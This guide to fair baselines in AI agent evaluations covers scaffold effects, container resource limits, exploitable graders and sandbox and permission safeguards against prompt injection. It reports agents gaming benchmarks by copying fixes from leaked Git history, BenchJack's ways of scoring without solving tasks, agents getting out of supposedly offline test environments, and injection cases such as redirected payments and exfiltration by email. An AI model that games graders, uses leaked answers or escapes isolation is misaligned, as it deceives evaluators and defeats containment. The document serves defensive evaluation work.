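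Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in systems that design scaffolds automatically. ADAS and ShinkaEvolve each searched for a scaffold that would help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The random-sampling baseline generated 50 scaffolds and kept the best. Every method selected its best scaffold using the 30 questions from 2024, asked three times each, and the selected scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for each automated search, compared with about 5 for hand-designed majority votes. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that affects both groups. All the automatically designed scaffolds did worse on the new questions than the majority vote.

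ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was also no better than the one found by random sampling. Over ten repeated evaluations, it had a 49% chance of beating that scaffold in any one run. The researchers then retested the most promising fifth of the randomly sampled scaffolds with more repetitions before picking a winner, which produced a scaffold about as good as a ten-sample majority vote. Evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so a search over 50 can cost hundreds of dollars to match a baseline that needs no search.

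### Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

Three studies kept the model fixed to measure how much of the difference between a new system and its baseline could come from their different scaffolds alone.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, but pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points. All but the largest of those gaps could have been due to chance. Each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for example, got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

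The differences in accuracy were larger on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a single agent that alternates between thinking and acting. The second is a team with a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software error affecting Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart.

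Starace's ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had no text editor, and it had a web browser instead of a search tool. Some of the 28 points may come from these differences. The other two scaffolds, the team and the written plan, had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with the team and 86% with the written plan.

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds of its own. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tried all four with three models and found that changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each combination ran once on only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

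Scaffolds clearly affect cost, and they sometimes affect accuracy by more than the gains that papers report for new methods.

### A minimal baseline and a fuller one

Researchers studying software repair often have to choose between two ready-made baselines. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and leaves most decisions to the model. OpenHands is a much larger system that adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session. In July 2026, *SWE-Doctor* used mini-SWE-agent as a baseline and described it as strong and widely used despite its compact design.

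Three publications let the two be compared on the same models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) collected public results. The survey *Terminal Agents* (August 2026) has results for both on the same DeepSeek models. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (November 2026) ran both with GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Source | Model | Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
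|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, June | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 64.9% | 70.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, June | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| *Terminal Agents*, August | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Lite | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| *Terminal Agents*, August | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite | 58.8% | 68.8% |
| *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, November | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSWE | 44.3% | 46.9% |

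In the June figures, the minimal scaffold seems to have nearly caught up as models improved, going from 5.5 points behind to 0.8. Guo and colleagues warn that the results come from different sources with different settings, so part of that change may be unrelated to the scaffolds. In the August figures, the better of the two scaffolds varied by benchmark. A third system, SWE-agent, beat both on every benchmark, so neither would have been the strongest available baseline. In November, OpenHands led by 2.7 points but took 119 steps per task, compared with 49 for mini-SWE-agent.

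A baseline that is strong on one kind of work can be weak on another. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. A new command-line agent that scored 45% with GPT-5 would beat the first baseline by about 11 points and trail the second by almost 5.

Researchers can test an addition in both scaffolds to avoid depending on one. The November paper did this with its own method, SATISFIX, which raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 6.0 points and OpenHands' by 4.4. A gain that appears in two such different scaffolds is less likely to come from a defect in one of them.

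### Baselines that are unfairly strong

A baseline can also have an unfair advantage. τ-bench's official code includes a few-shot agent, whose prompt contains worked examples. While building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running this agent on the airline tasks. They then discovered that its examples included tasks from the test itself, so they threw out all the results. A new system could look worse than this agent only because it hadn't seen the answers.

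The final scores did not reveal the problem. The team found it by having a language model search the full transcripts for suspicious behaviour. The same kind of search turned up eight cases on another benchmark, AssistantBench, in which agents had found the official answers online. Evaluators should read transcripts from the baseline as well as the new system, and check every worked example against the test set.

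Sometimes a baseline does well because the test hardly depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-collection benchmark on which two leading models averaged 97.5 points and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The benchmark's scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission for every model, and the grader checked the answer's form but not whether the data were correct. When the researchers gave the scaffold's jobs to the models and graded the data itself, eight models that had scored nearly the same ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The script was a fair baseline, and its high score showed that the original test could not support claims about models.

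### How far published evaluations lag

Researchers can save money by copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper, but they then inherit that paper's model and settings. To measure how outdated those tend to be, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It then compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available when the tests took place, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and assigns GPT-5 a score of 150.

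Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 8 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on this scale. The papers' lag grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Those papers may have been prepared more carefully than most, so the typical lag could lie between the two estimates.

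The missing settings are just as much of a problem for anyone choosing a baseline. Among papers with available full text that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% said whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not focus on baselines in agent papers, and a lag doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. But nobody can exactly reproduce a score copied from another paper without knowing its settings, so evaluators should rerun the baseline themselves.

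### Setting up an equal comparison

The failures above suggest a procedure:

1. **Use the same model version.** Record the exact version, provider and reasoning setting, and run both systems during the same period. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, on the day of its release. They also note that "high" reasoning effort can mean different amounts of thinking at different providers.
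2. **Give both systems the same information about the task.** List the facts, hints, worked examples and helper routines that the new system receives, and make them available to the baseline. Do the same for tools, unless the tool is the improvement under test.
3. **Set an equal tuning allowance.** Let each side try the same number of configurations on development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks. Test each side's best few configurations again before choosing one, then freeze both systems.
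4. **Invite the baseline's authors to check the setup.** They know which settings matter and have a reason to object to bad ones. If they don't reply or don't agree, the paper should mention it.
5. **Publish all the prompts, settings and transcripts.** A reader who can see that one prompt contained the best known answer can judge what the comparison is worth.

The tuning allowance is the hardest part to get right, because the new system's developers may already have spent months adjusting it on similar tasks. Suppose each side may try 20 configurations on 30 development tasks, at $0.40 per task. The resulting limit of $240 each is easy to enforce, but it doesn't include that earlier work. The developers should at least report it, in staff time as well as money.

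An equal tuning allowance can also favour the simpler system. Random sampling has no settings of its own to tune, sequential sampling has three and ShinkaEvolve has tens, so 20 trials cover a much smaller share of ShinkaEvolve's possible settings. Evaluators can therefore report scores at several allowances, such as no tuning, $240 and $1,000. If the complex system scores higher only at $1,000, a buyer can decide whether the extra tuning is worth paying for.

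### Scaffolds built for one model

Developers adjust a scaffold to suit the model they build it with, so another model may be at a disadvantage when using it. On a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. In Starace's experiment, writing a plan first was the best approach for Gemini on the harder questions. On the easier ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% with this approach, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

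Letting each model use the scaffold that suits it best creates a different problem, because some scaffolds get more tuning than others. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated and less on the rest. A model could lead such a comparison because its scaffold was tuned more.

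It is better to run every model in every scaffold and report all the results. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini led Opus by about 69% to 56% with ReAct, but Opus led by 84% to 75% with the team. Testing with only one scaffold would have suggested a clear winner. The reversal disappears if the failed Anthropic runs count as wrong answers, which is another reason to publish all the results.

Tests of a new scaffold should run both it and the baseline with the model the new scaffold was built for and with the model the baseline was built for. If the new scaffold wins with both models, the result doesn't depend on a favourable pairing. If it wins only with its own model, the developers can claim that the pair works well, but not that the scaffold is better in general. Each scaffold should also get the same small allowance for adapting to the unfamiliar model.

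Sometimes it is fairest to let the baseline keep its older model. When Gideoni and colleagues had ADAS design scaffolds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse than with the older GPT-4o, often because its designs tried to draw plots or run code. They kept GPT-4o as the designer and used GPT-4.1 nano to answer the questions in every arm. Using the newer model for ADAS would have matched the models more closely but weakened the baseline.

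## Running both systems in the same sandbox

An agent that installs software, compiles code and runs tests needs a computer to work on. In an evaluation, this is usually a sandbox, most often a container, which is a self-contained set of files and programs that runs on a shared machine. A system whose container has more memory or a longer time limit can score higher than another system with the same model, prompts and tuning. This section covers the sandbox as part of the test setup, though a sandbox can also be a safeguard used as an alternative to the one under test.

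### What to equalise and record

| Setting | How a difference can affect the comparison |
|---|---|
| Container image (the operating system and files a container starts from) | A task may work in one version and fail in another |
| Guaranteed processor time and memory | On a busy machine, the system with the smaller guarantee runs more slowly |
| Hard limits | A container that exceeds its memory limit crashes, and the task usually counts as failed |
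| Time limits | The slower system loses tasks it would have finished |
| Concurrency (how many runs share a machine) | Runs compete for the network connection, so downloads take longer |
| Network access | One system can download tools, or look up the answer |
| Installed packages | One system spends time installing what the other already has |
| Starting files | Leftovers from an earlier run can help or get in the way |

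*SkillsBench* (2026) reports these settings well. It gives the base image (Ubuntu 24.04), the processor cores (1 to 4) and memory (2 to 10 GB) per task, the storage (10 GB) and the number of simultaneous runs (256). It also deletes each container after use, so nothing carries over to the next run.

A stated memory limit may not be enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026) set a limit of 8 GiB for each container but didn't enforce it, and containers sometimes used more. The prompt also stated the agents' memory allocation, so anyone who changes the allocation has to change the prompt too.

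Sometimes two designs seem to need different sandboxes. *BrainBench* (2026) tests two kinds of agent on analyzing brain recordings. BrainAgent has more memory and a network connection, partly because it calls its language model from inside the container. CodeAct runs its code in a smaller container with no network. Both differences have practical reasons, but if BrainAgent scores higher, the container may explain part of the gap. An evaluator could check by giving CodeAct the same memory and letting BrainAgent connect only to the model provider.

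### Six resource settings, one model

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment the company ran after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's resource specifications. Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees a container and the hard limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had used the benchmark's figure for both, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

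Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement, a difference too large to put down to chance. Extra resources had two distinct effects:

- **From 1× to 3×, they mostly prevented crashes.** Container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain. Most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
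- **Above 3×, they made the tasks easier.** Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued run had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Agents were also solving tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the standard data-science packages, which can use up a small container's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model does better.

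The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels are statistically indistinguishable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met that test. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the setups are documented and matched, because sampling error accounts for 1 or 2 points and moderate differences in resources can add almost 2 more. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb, based mainly on one benchmark and on Anthropic's own models. It's most useful for reading leaderboards, where each developer may have used different machines. Running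 both systems in identical sandboxes removes much of the problem, though small leads can still be due to chance.

### Equal limits can still favour one system

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits, using one scaffold for all models. Most gained 5 to 10 points when the limits were lifted, but some gained much more than others:

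| Model | With limits | Without limits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | +9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | +3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | +1.8 |

GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by six points with the limits and trailed it by one without them. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the exact changes are uncertain. The researchers found that running several tasks on one machine slowed downloads and left agents less time to work.

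Time limits can account for most of the difference between two scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with the reference agent Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. With GPT-5.4 and the standard time limits, Codex was about 20 points ahead. When both had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which a buyer may well want, but the standard scores made it seem able to solve many more tasks.

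For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated the benchmark's resources using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose processor, memory and time settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19.

Generous limits let systems spend very different amounts, so it is more important to report cost alongside the score. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still ran out of time on some tasks.

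Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade saved attempts, and if the third changes, old results stand. The move from 3.0 to 4.0 changed the first number, so a new system tested on 4.0 needs a baseline that was also run on 4.0.

### Answers left in the sandbox

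Many coding benchmarks give the agent a real project as it was just before someone fixed a bug. These projects use Git, software that keeps a history of every change. If the container includes later history, it also includes the fix. An agent can find the fix without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history to understand a bug, and points out that a human developer would have done the same.

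Gupta and colleagues found this leak in the public containers for SWE-bench Pro. They tested models in those containers and in cleaned copies with the later history removed:

| Model | Public containers | Cleaned containers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
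| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the public containers but 3.9 points lower in the cleaned ones, which didn't contain the leak. Both models had the same scaffold and files, but only Claude made much use of the leak.

A leak can also make a new prompt look more effective than it is. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to check a file's history before editing it, its score in the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. A developer could have presented that as a 15-point improvement over a baseline with the same model. In the cleaned containers, the model scored 49.7% with its ordinary prompt. The new prompt has no score in the cleaned containers, so some of the gain may come from legitimate use of older history, but the researchers attribute most of it to the leak.

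*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on problems in several programming languages. The software that built the containers had removed later history from Python projects but not from the others. After the researchers fixed this, none of the eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for this behaviour directly by using language models to review 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, at least one successful attempt deliberately exploited a flaw in 24% of the tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.7, 73% of those solved by Claude Fable 5 and 11% of those solved by Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The models had different setups, including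 different access to the network and to Git history, so the figures can't be used to rank their honesty. But they do show that an evaluator can't assume a leak helps a newer model and an older baseline equally.

Removing the Git history is not enough if the agent can find the same fix through a web search. Luo and colleagues describe a task repair that blocked the recorded exploit but left the protected information reachable by another route. They recommend replaying the old exploit, then letting agents attempt the repaired task from scratch and reviewing any new successes.

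Evaluators should also test the isolation, because neither a configuration file nor a sentence in the prompt proves that the container is offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and an OpenAI disclosure from the same year both reported that agents had got out of test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Evaluators should try every network route from inside the container before the test begins and monitor the logs while it runs.

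### Graders that an agent can alter

A grader is also vulnerable if the agent can change the files or programs it relies on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks at the University of California, Berkeley. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring points without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws of eight kinds:

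- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- Text in an answer can manipulate a language model that acts as the grader.
- The grader matches answers too loosely.
- The scoring rules omit necessary checks.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have changed.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

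BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows what a determined agent could do, though agents usually exploit benchmarks far less. For example, BenchJack could exploit almost every task in Terminal-Bench, but when Luo and colleagues reviewed six models' successes on version 2.1, they confirmed exploits in about 1% to 13% of the solved tasks.

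Even rare exploits can distort a comparison if the new system has had more chances than the baseline to pick them up through tuning. A program that searches for better scaffolds keeps the ones that score highest, including any that happen to exploit a grading flaw, while a baseline that nobody has tuned on the benchmark has not gone through this selection.

Repairs often failed when the agent and grader were poorly separated to begin with. After one round of fixes, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better isolation in their original design. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two.

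Two benchmark setups keep the grader out of the agent's reach. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, puts the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes, and its grading doesn't depend on the agent's software. The coding experiments in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) add the hidden tests only after the agent has stopped. Before grading, they restore any test files the agent changed, and they count a run as a failure if no tests can be found.

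### Floor checks and the reference solution

Evaluators can catch many faults with little effort by running three simple programs in the sandbox before they run either system. One does nothing, one answers at random and one carries out the reference solution. The first two should score close to zero, or at the known rate for guessing, and the third should score 100%.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes these checks in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on earlier research and the researchers' own experience. The checklist covers whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test, whether the grader recognises success correctly, and whether the benchmark reports its limitations. Among other things, it requires that every task start in a clean environment and that the agent have no access to the answers.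 Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, faults in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

An agent that does nothing can pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sends empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. This flaw is especially misleading in tests of safeguards, because a safeguard that blocked every action would seem to preserve more than a third of the agent's usefulness.

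**Answering at random.** Benchmark designers who follow the checklist make sure that agents can't succeed by guessing or listing every possible answer. When guessing can't be ruled out, its success rate is still useful to know. In the hidden-information task described earlier, for example, both debate and majority voting did worse than guessing would have.

If a task's reference solution, which is known to be correct, fails, the task or the sandbox is faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found 12 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that were affected by changes after the benchmark's release, such as changes to software packages or websites the tasks depended on. Rerunning the reference solution helps detect such problems. The researchers also used it to set resource limits of at least 1.5 times what the solution and its tests needed.

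The reference solution should run several times, at the same concurrency as the real test, because some graders give inconsistent results. Even if it passes every time, the task may be unfair, because the grader may reject other correct solutions.

### When faults cancel

SWE-bench Pro had many tasks like that. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were identified as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

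The audit found four main faults. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions omitted requirements that could not reasonably be inferred. Other tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed, and some instructions were misleading about the correct behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

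The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of tasks are sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. On those tasks, the tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the original fix.

As with τ-bench's grader, giving both systems the same tasks doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel. That depends on how much each system's score changes:

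measured gain = true gain + (error in the new system's score − error in the baseline's score)

Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible, so both systems fail them. On the remaining tasks, the new system scores 60% and the baseline 50%. Their overall scores are then 42% and 35%, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. The lead also shrinks to 7 points if those tasks are instead broken in a way that lets both systems pass them all, with scores of 72% and 65%. The better system still scores higher in both cases, but the errors don't fully cancel because they change the two systems' scores by different amounts.

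Other faults reward particular behaviour and can reverse the result:

| Fault | System it favours |
|---|---|
| Tests that demand unstated details | The one whose code happens to resemble the original fix |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | The one that stops early |
| The fix remains in the project history | The one that reads the history |
| Credit for doing nothing | The more cautious one |
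| Very tight memory or time limits | The leaner or faster one |

Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and tested 19 agents before and after. The overall ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958, but individual scores moved by as much as 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks. The broken tasks had mainly lowered the scores of strong agents, so comparing a strong new system with a weak baseline on the original tasks could have understated the new system's advantage.

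Evaluators who can't repair a benchmark's broken tasks can report results for all tasks and, separately, for the sound ones. They should decide which tasks to exclude before seeing either system's results. Otherwise, they might remove tasks that favour the baseline. If the new system leads on the full benchmark but not on the sound tasks, the broken tasks probably account for its lead.

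## Comparing a new safety measure with isolation and restricted permissions

A new safeguard is worth adding only if it prevents harm that a competent operator's ordinary precautions would not. The baseline therefore needs to include those precautions, such as limits on which files an agent can open, which servers it can contact and what its tools can do.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a layer that checks a language model's proposed actions before a business application carries them out. Their baseline switched off the layer's permission filtering, validation and confirmation steps but kept the application's own authorisation checks. Removing those as well would have given the model direct access to the database, which they call "not a realistic baseline". The application's checks stopped three unauthorised actions in the baseline. If the baseline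 had lacked those checks, all three would have counted as prevented by the new layer.

In the comparison arm, the agent still changed the wrong record twice. The application allowed both changes because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were well formed. With the full layer, the agent took no harmful actions and completed 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 17 without it. Two prevented errors are weak evidence, and an ordinary confirmation step might have caught both, but the application's permissions could not have stopped either one.

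### Building the baseline layer by layer

The ordinary limits run from those that suit any program to those that depend on the task. An evaluator can add them in this order and measure attack success and utility after each one:

| Layer | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| File limits enforced by the operating system | Reading private keys, or changing files outside the project | Damage to the project's own files |
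| Network limits enforced by the operating system | Contacting unapproved servers to leak data or download malware | Leaks through an approved server |
| Short-lived credentials, outside the sandbox where possible | Theft of a key that an attacker could use later | Misuse of the agent's access while the job is running |
| Read-only defaults | Unwanted changes, messages and payments | False or manipulated answers |
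| Only the tools the task needs | Actions unrelated to the task | Misuse of a tool the task needs |
| Rules on tool arguments | A permitted tool used with a forbidden recipient or amount | A permitted action on the wrong record |

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the keys that give access to other machines. Without file limits, the agent could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even with both limits, an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to a project can damage it.

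Credentials need their own layer of protection because a stolen key still works after the agent has stopped. Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), points out that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot be stolen from it. If the agent has to hold a key, an early expiry date limits how long a thief can use it.

None of the first three layers can stop an agent from misusing a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that may send email. An attacker's instructions can make it send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, and a sandbox that permits email will let the message through. Tool restrictions and argument rules prevent some of this misuse.

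The bill-paying task from AgentDojo's bank setting also shows the limits of those restrictions. The agent needs to read the file that contains the bill and use the payment tool, so removing unnecessary tools won't stop an instruction in that file from making the agent send money to an attacker. A rule that allows payments only to the account on the bill would still permit the wrong payment, because an attacker who can edit the file could also change the account number.

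### Sandboxes in deployed coding agents

A sandboxed baseline is easiest to justify for coding agents, because many already include a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven systems as of July 2026. OpenAI's Codex had the most extensive sandbox, and Google's Gemini CLI also supported sandboxing on Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and Mistral Vibe had none. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), however, Claude Code starts in read-only mode and asks before writing anything.

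Zed, a code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. The agent can't use the network, write outside the project or change the project's Git folder. The last rule matters because an agent could plant a script there that later runs outside the sandbox.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies sell the products they measured, and neither figure measures how much harm the sandboxes prevent. The figures do suggest that a sandboxed baseline can be more useful than one that asks permission for every command, so a new safeguard has to beat the sandbox on convenience as well.

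*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested which limits hold in three command-line agents: Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In the default mode, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt protected a restricted file path. In a mode that bypasses approvals, only Gemini CLI's file tool still checked the path, but Gemini's model reached the path through the command line in all five runs. For network access, the built-in tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which server they were contacting, but commands could reach the restricted server in all three agents.

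These tests are small and the products change often, but the results show why "sandboxed" is too vague a description of a baseline. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, covers commands but not its file tools or any external tool servers the user has connected. An evaluator should list what runs inside the sandbox and try to break out through each tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network routes.

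### The tool filter

AgentDojo includes a simple way to limit tools for each task. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model lists the tools needed for the user's request, and the scaffold removes the rest. If the user wants a summary of their emails, for example, the scaffold can remove the tool for sending email and leave the one for reading it.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter lowered attack success to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals require changing or sending something.

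The filter fails when nobody can predict which tools the agent will need, as when the user asks it to carry out a to-do list that the agent hasn't read yet. It also fails when the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the security cases. Still, the filter needs only a short prompt and one extra model call, so a more elaborate safeguard should have to outperform it.

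### Progent's rules on arguments

The tool filter either allows a tool or removes it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about how the agent can use each tool, such as allowing Slack messages to only one person. A program checks all tool calls against the rules and blocks any that don't match one.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

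1. At first, the rules only allow a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model restricts Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

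Progent treats updates that add permissions differently from those that remove them. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, an update to *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and otherwise an expansion. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, determines which it is. Narrowings, such as the one in step 3, take effect automatically. Expansions, such as those in steps 2 and 4, need approval from a person or a preset rule. An injection therefore can't add permissions without anyone noticing, though a careless user might still approve them.

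Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% with no safeguard to 1.0% while preserving utility. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically, to represent a user who agrees to everything. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so there was little to review.

The 38.9-point reduction is relative to an undefended agent. Shi and colleagues also tested the tool filter, which let more attacks through than Progent and reduced utility more. Progent therefore improves on the filter, but by less than 38.9 points. The gain over no safeguard also depends on the model. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 6.8%, which Progent reduced to 0.5%.

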